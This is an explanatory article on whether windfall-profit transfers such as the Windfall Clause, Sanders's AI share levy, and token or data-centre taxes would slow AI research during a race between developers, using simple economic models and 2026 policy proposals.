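# Does Redistributing Windfall Profits Slow AI Research During a Race Between Developers?

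## What a windfall transfer is, and who would pay it

A windfall transfer moves part of a company's exceptionally large profits to the public, to charitable causes, or to a government-run fund. Some transfers are voluntary and others compulsory, and some move shares instead of money. The idea comes up in debates about artificial intelligence because only a few companies develop the most capable systems, and one of them might come to earn more than any company before it. Supporters want to use the money to help people who lose their work to AI, or more broadly to share the gains from a technology whose risks everyone bears.

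Suppose three developers are racing to build the most capable system. One pulls ahead, earns $100 billion in a year, and gives $30 billion of that to a public fund because of an earlier promise or a law. Its rivals have no such profits yet, so they owe nothing and keep spending on research as before. The leader has $30 billion less to spend, and all three now know that winning is less profitable than it seemed. Economists, AI researchers and politicians disagree about whether such a transfer slows AI research, raises prices for customers, or eases or increases the pressure to cut corners, partly because they have different transfers in mind.

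### Profit and its parts

The effect of a windfall transfer depends largely on which part of profit it takes. Profit is revenue less costs, so a developer that sells $20 billion of AI services in a year and spends $17 billion makes a profit of $3 billion. Suppose investors have put $10 billion into the developer and, given the risk, required a return of at least 12% a year. The normal return, which is just enough to make the investment worthwhile, is then $1.2 billion. The remaining $1.8 billion is economic rent, which is profit the investors would have gone ahead without.

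Windfall profit is a looser term. It means profit far above what a firm needed to expect in order to invest, and each proposal sets its own threshold. Expected profit accounts for the chance of failure. A $10 billion project with a one-in-five chance of success has to bring in $50 billion when it succeeds to break even on average, so an observer who looks only at the winner will mistake much of that $50 billion for rent.

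The marginal rate of a transfer is the share it takes of the next dollar of profit, and the average rate is the share it takes of total profit. A 50% tax on profit above $2 billion costs the developer in the example $500 million, which is less than 17% of its profit, but it takes 50 cents of every further dollar. A firm deciding whether to expand looks mainly at the marginal rate, while one deciding whether to enter the race cares more about the average rate.

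The tax also affects where research money comes from. Internal finance is money a firm keeps from its own profits, and external finance is money it raises from investors and lenders. If the developer wants to spend $8 billion on new data centres and can cover $3 billion from profit, it must raise $5 billion externally. The $500 million tax increases that amount to $5.5 billion.

### What each transfer falls on

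The least coercive arrangement is a voluntary pledge, which binds only the companies that sign it. The Windfall Clause, described below, is the most detailed such pledge for AI.

Governments could also compel the transfer by taxing profit above a threshold. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, favours a tax on AI companies' excess profits alongside taxes on digital advertising and data, according to Infostart's *AI- és robotadót szorgalmaznak* (2026), a Hungarian overview of the American proposals. The Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, describes Kelly's plan as less settled, with the industry paying into an "AI Horizon Fund" and taxes on profits or revenues among the options.

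A levy in shares takes ownership instead of cash. If a company with 100 million shares issues another 100 million to a public trust, it transfers half its ownership without paying any cash. Legal scholars describe the mechanism in LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time 50% levy of this kind on AI companies with annual sales of $200 million or more, according to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). Because a share is a claim on all later profit, the trust acquires half of the normal return as well as half of the rent.

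A cap on investors' returns works like a profits tax whose marginal rate jumps from zero to 100% at the cap. Under a cap of ten times the original stake, someone who invested $1 billion keeps the first $10 billion and nothing after that. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, once capped its investors' returns in this way.

Developers owe taxes on revenue or on tokens even when they make no profit. Tokens are the fragments of words that language models process, and developers commonly bill by the token. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI’s Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) defines a token tax as a surcharge on the use of a model at the point of sale. A 5% tax on the revenue of the developer in the example comes to $1 billion, whether it makes or loses $3 billion that year. Such taxes are not strictly transfers of windfall profit, but legislators propose them with the same aims. *A new bill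 would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would spend the proceeds on housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI firms promise to donate a rising share of any extreme profits they earn, and that they do so before any of them has a serious prospect of such profits. It defines extreme profits as those a firm could not earn without fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. The obligation depends on the firm's profits as a share of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. The rates are marginal, as in an income tax.

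| Profits as a share of GWP | Marginal rate | Profits in a $268 trillion economy | Profits in a $128 trillion economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | up to $268 billion | up to $128 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $268 billion to $2.68 trillion | $128 billion to $1.28 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2.68 trillion to $26.8 trillion | $1.28 trillion to $12.8 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | above $26.8 trillion | above $12.8 trillion |

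Their worked example has a firm earning $5 trillion from AI in 2060, in a world economy of $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The firm owes nothing on its first $268 billion, 1% on the next $2.412 trillion ($24.12 billion), and 20% on the last $2.32 trillion ($464 billion), for a total of $488.12 billion a year. Its marginal rate is 20% and its average rate is just under 10%.

The promise's expected cost is much lower on the day a firm signs it. O'Keefe and colleagues assumed that a firm in 2019 had a 1% chance of reaching those profits by 2060 and would then pay $488.12 billion a year forever. Discounting the payments at 10% a year, they calculated an expected present cost of $649 million, about 60% more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave away that year. The figure is probably too low. It matches a calculation that multiplies the sum by 0.9 for each of 41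 years, whereas the usual method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives about $980 million.

Either number is small for a giant company, which makes the donation easier to defend legally. Directors of an American company must act in its interest, and courts assess a gift by its expected cost when the directors agreed to it. But a firm with a 10% chance of the windfall would face ten times the expected cost of a firm with a 1% chance, so the argument was easier to make in 2019 than it is for a developer near the front of the race now. A low expected cost also doesn't show whether the clause would slow research, because discounting for time and for the odds of winning reduces the expected profit by the same factors as the expected donation. The clause in this example takes about 10% of the winnings whether the odds of winning are one in a hundred or one in two.

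Two of the schedule's aims directly concern competition. The first is that a signatory should always gain by earning more, which any marginal rate below 100% ensures. The second is that it should stay competitive with developers that have not signed. This is harder to ensure because it depends on what those developers do with the money they keep. The low starting rates help, but only while profits are modest by the clause's standards.

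O'Keefe and colleagues concede that taxation might be better overall than a pledge. But they argue that the clause needs the consent of individual firms instead of a political majority, and that a private donor can send money across borders more easily than a national treasury can. They also allow for drafting the clause so that a firm owes less once its clause payments and taxes together exceed some reasonable limit.

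### Who is near the threshold

The IMF's April *World Economic Outlook* (2026) projected world output of $126.3 trillion in 2026. The fund's October forecasts, charted in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), raise that to more than $128 trillion. The clause's first threshold, one-thousandth of world output, is therefore about $128 billion of annual profit.

Tax data give a rough idea of which companies earn that much. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, cites large technology companies' federal tax breaks and effective tax rates for 2025. If a tax break is the gap between tax at the full 21% rate and the tax a company actually paid, dividing the break by the difference between the two rates gives the company's profit. Alphabet, Google's parent, had breaks of $18.4 billion and a rate of 7.9%, which implies a pre-tax profit of about $140 billion. The same calculation gives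 roughly $100 billion for Microsoft, $89 billion for Amazon and $79 billion for Meta. These estimates exclude profits that the US does not tax, so Microsoft may be closer to the threshold than its figure suggests. Nvidia, which makes most of the advanced chips that AI runs on, is also very profitable, but Ramzanali gives no tax rate for it, so its profit can't be estimated this way.

So Alphabet is over the threshold if all its profits count, but it would owe very little. World output in 2025 was $118.2 trillion, which put that year's threshold at $118 billion. Alphabet would owe 1% of the roughly $22 billion above that, or about $220 million. The 20% rate begines only at $1.28 trillion in today's economy. Hindustan Times' *How the AI boom could worsen the rich world’s fiscal crunch* reports that American companies' pre-tax earnings grew by $1.2 trillion, or 30%, in a year, which implies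 a total of about $5.2 trillion. A single firm would have to earn about a quarter of that to reach the 20% rate.

It is also doubtful that all of Alphabet's profits should count. The clause defines a windfall in terms of AI breakthroughs, and the British magazine Prospect points out that the big technology companies make most of their money from other things, such as phones for Apple and software for Microsoft. Companies that mainly develop AI are nowhere near a windfall. Ramzanali writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI are not profitable, although Anthropic declared a profit for the second quarter of 2026, to the disbelief of many industry watchers.

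Oddly, the schedule also depends on the size of a company's profit and not on how much of that profit is rent. A company with $2 trillion of capital and a normal return of 10% earns $200 billion a year, which is well past the first threshold, though none of it is rent. But a small firm that earns an enormous rent relative to its investment owes nothing.

For now, who pays depends on what is charged. A transfer that applies only to very large profits would fall on a few established technology giants and spare the specialist AI developers. A tax on revenue, or a levy paid in shares and triggered by sales, would reach those developers immediately. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), a hostile account of the Sanders bill, makes the same point about the bill's sales test, which covers companies that have not yet made a profit.

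### Proposals in late 2026

Some kind of transfer gained unlikely supporters in 2026. In April OpenAI published a policy paper calling for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. It also backed higher taxes on profits and capital gains and "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven returns", according to City AM's *OpenAI calls for ‘tax on automated labour’*. Sanders published his bill in June. According to WTOP News' *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI’s economic impact* (2026), President Donald Trump said that month that he would meet AI executives to talk about "giving back something to the public", and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains could pay for a universal basic income. Amodei has also proposed a token tax, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for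 Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, which surveyed such ideas and found most of them short on detail.

By July, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the US government 5% of the company (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested that Anthropic, Meta and Google do the same. Prospect interprets the offer as cheap insurance, because a government that owns shares in AI companies has a reason to want them to succeed and a reason not to regulate them hard. If that is right, a transfer of shares could speed up the race through the government's incentives rather than through research budgets. The Trump administration already owns stakes in 41 companies, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, and Trump has said he would have "loved" one in Nvidia.

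The November elections then gave the Democrats both houses of Congress, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Since then, a tax on data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, has gathered the most momentum. Senator Ron Wyden, who will chair the committee in charge of tax, has a draft that would tax data centres' gross revenue at a rate still "to be determined", and Senator Ruben Gallego has suggested 10%, according to Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026). Wyden's draft would also deny data-centre investments several tax breaks, including the credit for research spending. The law firm Akin, in *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026), doubts that the whole package will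 pass but thinks removing the tax breaks is an easy target. These measures don't depend on a windfall, so they would raise the cost of computing for every developer that uses an American data centre, including those that lose money.

Any such law also needs Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, and Infostart describes the White House as committed to deregulating the industry. In Britain, the Treasury is studying taxes on AI systems and on the profits of companies that gain from them but has made no decision, according to *هل تدفع الروبوتات الضرائب؟*, the Saudi newspaper Okaz's summary of a Daily Telegraph report.

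There are four views on how a transfer would affect the race. The first is that research would decline, because developers invest in the hope of very large profits and fund part of their work from existing profits. The second is that research would not change, because a transfer taken only from economic rent would leave every worthwhile investment still worth making. The third is that the race would slow and that this would be good, because developers with less to win have less reason to skimp on safety. The fourth is that rivals outside the arrangement would take the lead, or the race would become more dangerous, because a transfer weakens the developers that accept it, and those may be the more careful ones.

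## The case that a transfer cuts research

The loudest advocates of the view that research would fall are free-market economists and think tanks in Washington, who attacked the Sanders bill in the summer of 2026. Much of their criticism concerns government control rather than money. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, for instance, fears that officials with a stake in AI companies would decide which systems get built, and he thinks broad-based taxes would be more sensible than public ownership. Even if he is right, it is still unclear whether a transfer without government control would reduce research.

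The economic case against transfers is that they may reduce research in two ways, either of which can happen without the other. A transfer may take cash that a profitable company would have spent on research. It may also shrink the payoff that persuades investors to fund research, which matters even to a company that has never made a profit.

### The cash channel

A company that wants to build a warehouse can borrow against it, because the lender can inspect the building and sell it if the company defaults. A half-finished method for training AI models is much worse collateral, because the lender can't easily sell it and the company can't describe it in detail without helping its rivals. Hall, in *The Financing of Innovative Firms*, attributes the extra cost of outside money to two problems. The firm knows more about its chances than investors do (asymmetric information), and the people who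 spend the money may not do what investors would want (moral hazard).

Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf showed in 1984 that asymmetric information alone can stop a good project. Suppose a developer's business is really worth $30 billion, but investors can't distinguish it from another developer's business worth $10 billion, so they value each at $20 billion. The first developer wants to spend $10 billion on a project that will be worth $12 billion. If it sells shares to raise the whole sum, investors expect the enlarged company to be worth $32 billion and ask for 10/32 of it. The original owners keep 69% of a company that is really worth $42 billion, or $28.9 billion. They had $30 billion before, so they turn the project down, although it would create $2 billion of value.

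The developer would go ahead with the $10 billion project if it had all the cash itself. If a levy takes some of that cash, the developer has to replace it by selling shares for less than they are worth, which costs its owners about $310 million for every billion raised. With a $3 billion levy, this extra cost is $0.9 billion, and the project is still worthwhile. With a $7 billion levy, it is $2.2 billion, and the owners cancel the whole project. Depending on its size, a levy can therefore leave research unchanged or cut it by more than a dollar for every dollar the levy raises.

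How common such cases are depends on the firm. Hall and Lerner (2009) reviewed the evidence in *The Financing of R&D and Innovation* and concluded that small and new innovative firms pay a high price for capital, which venture capital only partly relieves. The evidence on large firms was mixed, although large established firms seem to prefer internal funds and manage their cash flow to have them available. The small firms that most need their own cash have no windfall to tax, which weakens the argument.

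Schrager (2026), in *AI might be a great investment*, opposes public stakes in AI companies partly because American capital markets are the largest and most liquid in the world and tend to be good at funding innovation. She concludes that AI needs no public subsidy. If she is right, a large developer can also replace cash lost to a transfer without much trouble, which further weakens the case that a transfer cuts research.

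The cash argument also applies poorly to some transfers. R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* warns that AI firms "would lose their ability to reinvest" their receipts. That would be true of a 50% tax on receipts, but the bill uses receipts only to decide which companies must give up shares, and it doesn't take cash from them.

A different provision of the bill threatens research budgets more. Companies would have to separate their AI business from their other businesses, and Reason reports that the AI business could no longer share financing with companies outside AI. The provision isn't a tax, but R Street Institute points out that a large technology company that pays for its AI research out of advertising profits would lose that source of money.

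The companies could also lose cash later. Each year the public fund would pay citizens 5% of the average value of its shares, or $350 billion if the fund is worth $7 trillion, as Sanders estimates. R Street Institute expects presidents to press the companies for short-term results so that voters get their dividend, especially before elections. If the companies responded by paying out money they would have spent on research, the levy in shares would have much the same effect as a levy in cash.

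The cash channel therefore operates only if a transfer takes money from a company that funds research out of profit and finds outside money expensive. The company must also respond by cutting research rather than dividends, share buybacks or reserves.

### The payoff channel

AI developers raise much of their money from investors who expect future profits. Bunn and Muresianu (2026), in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, note that the dramatic rise in AI companies' share prices does not yet reflect taxable profits. Investors are paying now for profits they may not get, so how much of those profits they expect to keep should affect how much they invest.

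An investor puts $1 billion into each of ten developers. Nine fail, and the tenth returns $12 billion, a gain of $2 billion on the $10 billion invested. A 20% levy on the winner's $11 billion profit takes $2.2 billion, which turns the investor's overall gain into a loss of $200 million, because nobody refunds 20% of the losses on the nine failures. An investor who expects this will not invest.

In practice, developers can also spend less without giving up entirely. Suppose a firm that spends *x* billion dollars on research has a probability of 0.1√*x* of winning a prize of $100 billion. Its expected profit, in billions, is 10√*x* − *x*. Each extra billion spent on research adds about 5/√*x* billion to its expected winnings, so the firm should keep spending until the gain falls to $1 billion, at *x* = 25. It therefore spends $25 billion and has a 50% chance of winning.

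Now a levy takes 20% of the prize, and the firm can't deduct its research costs. Its expected profit becomes 8√*x* − *x*, and each extra billion of research adds only 4/√*x* billion to its expected after-levy prize. That gain falls to the billion spent at *x* = 16, so the firm cuts research spending by 36%, from $25 billion to $16 billion. In general, the firm spends 25 × (1 − *t*)² billion dollars, where *t* is the share of the prize that the levy takes.

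Spending falls by more than 20% because the return on the last billion of research rises slowly as the firm cuts back. Before the levy, that last billion brought in exactly $1 billion of expected winnings. With the levy, the firm keeps only $800 million of that. To keep $1 billion, it has to cut back until the last billion brings in $1.25 billion before the levy is deducted. The firm drops its least promising work first, so cutting back raises the return, but spending has to fall by 36% to raise it by a quarter.

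How far spending falls therefore depends on how fast the returns to research diminish. If the probability of winning is proportional to *x* to the power *b* (the example used *b* = 0.5), spending falls to (1 − *t*) to the power 1/(1 − *b*) times its original level.

| *b* | Doubling research raises the chance of winning by | Fall in research if the levy takes 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
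| 0.2 | 15% | 12% | 24% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 19% | 36% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 74% | 41% | 67% | 97% |

The 10% column is roughly the rate the Windfall Clause would take in O'Keefe and colleagues' example of a firm earning $5 trillion. Even that rate would cut research by two fifths if returns diminish slowly. Some people believe they do in AI, where developers have kept finding that more computing power produces better models.

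Other features of the model strengthen the case that a transfer cuts research, though. The model measures spending, which falls by more than the chance of success. In the main example, that chance drops by a fifth, from 50% to 40%. The model also lets the firm adjust its spending smoothly. If the firm could only accept or reject a single $25 billion project with an even chance of winning, it would go ahead at any levy rate below 50% and abandon the project at any higher rate, so a 20% levy would change nothing. Finally, the model assumes the firm cares only about money. A founder who wants to build the technology for its own sake, or who dreads a rival's victory, will respond less to a levy.

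The assumption about costs matters most. The 36% fall comes from a levy that takes a fifth of the winnings and covers none of the research costs. A revenue tax with no deductions is such a levy, as is a profits tax that ignores losses from earlier failures. Token taxes also reduce the payoff, because they make AI more expensive to use and so shrink the market for it. Bunn and Muresianu object to them for penalising the adoption of a new technology.

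American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* points out that the Sanders levy, which its supporters call a one-time tax, also applies to every later issue of shares. A developer that sold new shares to pay for research would have to give the Treasury an equal number for nothing. The existing owners would bear the whole cost of the new money and get half of what it earned. In the model, that is a 50% levy without deductions, which cuts research from $25 billion to $6.25 billion. If the Treasury instead took its half once, and later share issues diluted its stake like everyone else's, it would bear half the cost of new money and the owners would still choose $25 billion. Most of the cut in research in this example therefore comes from the clause that keeps the government's share at half.

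According to a summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, the levy would also apply to new AI companies once they grew large enough to qualify. The owners of a start-up worth $10 billion would lose $5 billion if its annual sales rose from $199 million to $200 million. Jeffrey Depp, in Truth on the Market's *The Fatal Conceit Gets a GPU Cluster*, expects firms to organise themselves around that threshold instead of around what customers want. Schrager thinks public stakes would also raise the cost of capital for start-ups, because investors would expect the government to favour the companies it already owned.

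Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, list higher taxes on capital among the reasonable responses if AI sends most new income to the owners of capital, but they say such taxes would reduce saving, investment and growth, and that a country acting alone would lose more because capital can move abroad. However, they are discussing taxes on capital in general, which fall on the normal return as well as on rent. Nicastro (2026), in *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, makes a similar argument against OpenAI's tax proposals, citing Cato Institute research that links higher corporate tax rates with less research and fewer patents.

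### How much of the surplus is a reward

It is only partly true that a government could take much of an AI race winner's surplus and lose nothing because the winner would earn far more than it needed. Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) explain why in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*. Their explanation is useful to the case against a transfer because they favour taxing innovators' rents. The surplus, they write, "rewards innovators for what they accomplish". They count it as rent only where it exceeds the cost of innovating, and if anyone can enter the contest, competition drives the expected rent to zero.

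Suppose each developer must spend $25 billion for an equal chance at a $100 billion prize. Four developers will enter, because a quarter of the prize just covers the cost. With five, each would lose money on average. The winner ends up $75 billion ahead, an apparent windfall, but the four developers together make no profit. If a levy takes 20% of the prize, four developers can no longer expect to break even, but three can. One drops out, and total research spending falls from $100 billion to $75 billion.

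AI research is not open to everyone in this way. Korinek and Stiglitz list several barriers to entry that create real rent, including scarce talent, first-mover advantages, and intellectual property monopolies, and all of them are plausible in AI. But their paper is theoretical and doesn't estimate how much of the surplus is rent. They doubt that taxing returns above a very high threshold does much harm, and see little reason to think Bill Gates would have innovated less had he known that the government would take half of his returns above $10 billion. That is a guess about one founder, and it applies less to the investors who supply tens of billions of dollars to a developer that may fail.

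In later work for Brookings, Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue that some tax reforms make sense now, while others would undermine efficiency until AI systems are far more autonomous. A tax could do a lot of harm while developers are deciding how much to spend on the race, even if it would do little once the race is over.

Some critics would accept a tax that actually fell on rent. In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, Muresianu opposes special taxes on AI but suggests that the ordinary corporate tax could focus on "supernormal" profits by letting companies deduct all their capital and labour costs. His disagreement with Korinek and Stiglitz is therefore largely about whether a levy aimed at AI companies would separate rent from the reward for taking risks, or take a share of whatever the winners earned.

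### Why investors may not believe the rate

Everything so far assumes that investors know how much a transfer will take, but they may not believe what the government tells them. Once a developer has done its research, the money is spent, and a higher levy can't undo the discovery. The government then gains by taking more than it said it would. Investors can anticipate this, so they invest less from the start. Economists call this the hold-up problem.

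In the model, if the government promises to take 20% and the firm believes it, the firm spends $16 billion on research and has a 40% chance of winning, so the government can expect $8 billion. The government has a strong incentive to break its promise once the research is done, because taking 80% would raise its expected revenue to $32 billion. But a firm that foresees the 80% rate spends only $1 billion and has a 10% chance of winning. The government can then expect the same $8 billion as if it had kept its promise, but research spending is one sixteenth as large.

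Critics give several reasons to expect broken promises. The Hoover Institution predicts that populist politicians will ignore the incentives for innovation and take part of the gains from AI to help pay for pensions. *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders's Sovereign Wealth Fund* (DeHaven 2026) argues that once the government demands shares in private firms, it has conceded the principle, and later governments can extend it to any industry they consider important. Investors also worry that politics will set the rate, and even Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the legal scholars who designed the tax in shares, leave it open. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Bernie Sanders Proposes To Seize Half-Ownership of Large AI Firms*, they want the tax to crowd out private investment only "minimally" but concede that the actual rate "will largely be a political question".

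Constitutional law could make a promise credible. The American government may not take private property without just compensation, and the law professor Ilya Somin argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that seizing half of a company's stock plainly breaks this rule. He writes that if the government could avoid the rule by calling the seizure a tax, it could take virtually any property the same way. A court ruling in favour of the Sanders levy would therefore frighten investors well beyond AI.

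How easily a government can increase a transfer depends on its form. Dynan and colleagues observe that a president and a narrow majority in Congress can change a tax rate, whereas acquiring or giving up ownership stakes faces larger political and legal obstacles. If so, a government that had settled for 5% of a company would find it harder to move to 50% than to raise a tax by the same amount, which counts against DeHaven's slippery slope argument. The Windfall Clause makes increases even harder because a firm agrees to its rates in advance, but a legislature could still tax the firm as well.

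The risk of hold-up exists even without a transfer. A company that earned $1 trillion a year from AI would attract demands for new taxes whatever Congress had done in 2026, and investors presumably know it. The trust argument therefore counts against a transfer only if adopting one makes a later, larger seizure more likely. DeHaven thinks it would, but a moderate early settlement might instead ease some of the anger over the issue and leave investors more secure than they are now.

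Governments have a reason to keep their promises because they usually want companies to invest again. Oil producers and the governments that tax them have tested this many times. But this reason is weaker if people believe the AI race will have one decisive winner, because a government facing that winner would have little further research to protect.

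## The case that taking only surplus profit leaves research unchanged

A levy discourages research when it takes part of the profit from successes but leaves the developer to pay for all of the failures. Most of this objection would disappear if the government also paid its share of the costs. The American economist E. Cary Brown analysed such a tax in 1948, and *The Cash Flow Corporate Income Tax* (King, 1987) explains how it would work. A company pays tax on its sales receipts minus what it spends on producing the goods it sells. It deducts investments such as machines and buildings in full straight away, but can't deduct interest. If the difference is negative, the government pays the company.

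Suppose investors require a 10% return, and a developer can spend $100 million on computers that will bring in $110 million after one year. The project is only just worthwhile. Under a 20% cash-flow tax, the government pays $20 million of the cost and takes $22 million of the receipts. The owners put in $80 million and get back $88 million, which is still a 10% return. The government also earns 10%, no more than investors require. It earns more than that only when the project does. For example, if the computers bring in $130 million instead, the government gets $26 million for its $20 million.

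If the developer could instead deduct the cost only when the money came in, the tax would take 20% of the $10 million profit and leave the owners with $108 million on an outlay of $100 million. That is an 8% return, so they would not invest.

Immediate deduction also eases the shortage of cash. The developer that earns $3 billion and wants to spend $8 billion on data centres has to raise $5 billion from outside. Under a 20% cash-flow tax with no threshold, the government pays it 20% of that $5 billion gap, or $1 billion, so it has to raise only $4 billion.

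### The algebra of a shared cost

The same reasoning applies to a research race. Take again the firm that spends *x* billion dollars and has a probability of 0.1√*x* of winning $100 billion. Its expected profit is 10√*x* − *x*, which is highest at *x* = 25. If the government takes 20% of the prize and refunds 20% of the cost, win or lose, the firm's expected profit becomes:

0.8 × 10√*x* − 0.8*x* = 0.8 × (10√*x* − *x*)

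The tax shrinks the profit from every possible level of spending by the same fifth, so the best level is still $25 billion.

Now suppose the firm can deduct its costs only if it wins. It then pays 20% of (100 − *x*) after a success and gets nothing back after a failure, so its expected profit is:

0.1√*x* × [100 − 0.2 × (100 − *x*)] − *x* = 8√*x* + 0.02*x*√*x* − *x*

The firm stops spending when another billion adds nothing to this expected profit, which happens when 4/√*x* + 0.03√*x* = 1. Multiplying by √*x* gives 0.03*x* − √*x* + 4 = 0, a quadratic equation in √*x*. The smaller solution is √*x* = (1 − √0.52)/0.06, or about 4.65, so the firm spends about $21.6 billion. (The larger solution would put the chance of winning above 100%.) With no deduction, expected profit is 8√*x* − *x*, and the firm spends $16 billion.

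| Treatment of research costs under a 20% tax | Research spending | Chance of winning | Expected tax revenue | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunded at 20%, win or lose | $25 billion | 50% | $5 billion | $20 billion |
| Deductible only after a win | $21.6 billion | 46% | $7.3 billion | $17.6 billion |
| Not deductible | $16 billion | 40% | $8 billion | $16 billion |

The refund costs the government money, so at a rate of 20% the neutral tax raises the least of the three. But because it doesn't discourage research, the government can set a higher rate. A cash-flow tax of 32% would raise the same $8 billion as the crude levy, keep research at $25 billion and leave the firm with $17 billion instead of $16 billion.

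Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, apply this tradition to AI. They advise governments not to tax the normal return, because that discourages investment, and to tax rent heavily wherever governments can identify it. They expect AI to produce a lot of rent, partly because a few companies may dominate the market and partly because some inputs, such as radio spectrum, satellite orbits and unique datasets, are hard or impossible to reproduce. They think taxes on identifiable rent could approach 100% without distorting investment if AI systems came to produce most of the economy's value. They suggest windfall taxes that apply above a set return as one practical way to tax rent.

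### Where neutrality breaks down

Korinek and Lockwood concede that a cash-flow tax falls only on rent if the government treats losses like gains, which is difficult in practice. In the model, the government would have to send $5 billion to an AI developer and, half the time, get nothing back. Few politicians would want to defend that payment after a failure.

A rent tax without refunds would give technology giants an advantage over specialist developers. A giant can deduct a failed AI project from its other profits, if the same tax applies to them, so it still chooses to spend $25 billion. A specialist has no profits to deduct the cost from until it wins, so it chooses to spend $21.6 billion.

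Paying refunds also causes problems when the rate is very high. At 80%, the owners bear only 20 cents of each dollar the firm spends, so they have little reason to stop managers from passing off luxuries as research. At exactly 100%, neither winning the race nor wasting money affects the owners' returns.

Korinek and Lockwood point out that a high realised return may also be payment for risk, and the winner's accounts alone can't show whether it is. A full refund largely avoids this problem, because a government that pays its share of every failure doesn't need to know how likely failure was. But the government can't refund costs that never appear in the accounts. A founder who gives up a salary of $2 million a year for five years to start a developer has invested $10 million, but the government refunds none of it and still takes 20% of the reward.

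Even a perfect refund leaves investment unchanged only if the tax rate stays the same, as Sinn (1989) notes. Bradford, a tax economist, warned that people invest less if they expect such a tax to rise and no transition rule compensates them. Suppose the firm in the model gets back 20% of its costs now but expects the government to take 40% of the prize later. Its expected profit is then 6√*x* − 0.8*x*, so it spends only about $14 billion, less than it would under a steady 20% levy with no refund.

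A profit threshold has the same effect as an expected tax rise. A developer below the threshold faces a zero rate, so it gets no refund for its research, but it pays 20% if it wins. This is the case in which the firm spends $16 billion. Exempting part of the prize reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. If the levy takes 20% only of winnings above $50 billion, the firm keeps $90 billion of the prize and spends $20.25 billion on research. The exemption doesn't grow with the firm's spending, so it doesn't offset any of the cost of an additional experiment.

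Most proposals for redistributing AI windfalls, including the Windfall Clause, have a threshold and no refund. They aren't taxes on rent in Brown's sense, even though they take money only from very profitable companies, so the case that they leave research unchanged needs a different basis.

### How far away the threshold is

The threshold may be too remote to affect today's decisions. O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected present cost of the Windfall Clause at only $649 million for a firm with a 1% chance of the windfall. That is about a tenth of what the chance is worth, but the chance may be only a small part of the firm's reason to invest.

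Suppose the firm's ordinary profits, which all fall below the threshold, have an expected present value of $500 billion. The clause then reduces the total payoff by about 0.13%. In the model, cutting the prize by that much would reduce research by about 0.25%, which is too little to notice.

This defence works only while investors are counting mainly on ordinary profits. Share prices suggest they may be. SpaceX, which describes itself as primarily an AI company, has been worth more than $2 trillion while losing billions of dollars a year, according to Dean Baker, an economist who writes for the Washington think tank CEPR. At 20 times earnings, a little above the long-run average for American shares, $2 trillion corresponds to an annual profit of $100 billion, which is below the clause's first threshold of about $128 billion. But the share price would be much the same if investors saw a 5%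 chance of $2 trillion a year and a 95% chance of nothing. The company's whole value would then depend on a windfall, and the clause would take about 8% of that profit.

The cost also grows quickly as the windfall approaches. If a firm had an even chance of reaching O'Keefe and colleagues' $5 trillion a year within five years, the expected present cost of its promise would be about $1.5 trillion, more than 2,000 times their estimate. By then investors would probably be paying mostly for the windfall, so the clause would take close to a tenth of their payoff. In the model, losing a tenth of the prize cuts research by 19%. A firm that signed when the promise was cheap would still set a new research budget every year, and the promise would reduce those budgets most near the end of the race.

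### Levies paid in shares

A government that owns half of a company receives half of its dividends and bears half of any fall in its value, which resembles Brown's tax. But this ownership has the same effect on research only if the government also pays for half of each new investment.

Senator Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would count receipts from AI data centres, AI hardware, advanced robotics and large AI models towards the $200 million threshold. The Treasury would receive half of every class of a company's stock. The president would appoint seven commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders. The commissioners would vote the shares and choose directors to pursue aims such as worker welfare and public safety, even against the company's financial interests. A company that handed over too few shares would have its levy recalculated at 60%.

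Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund, tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

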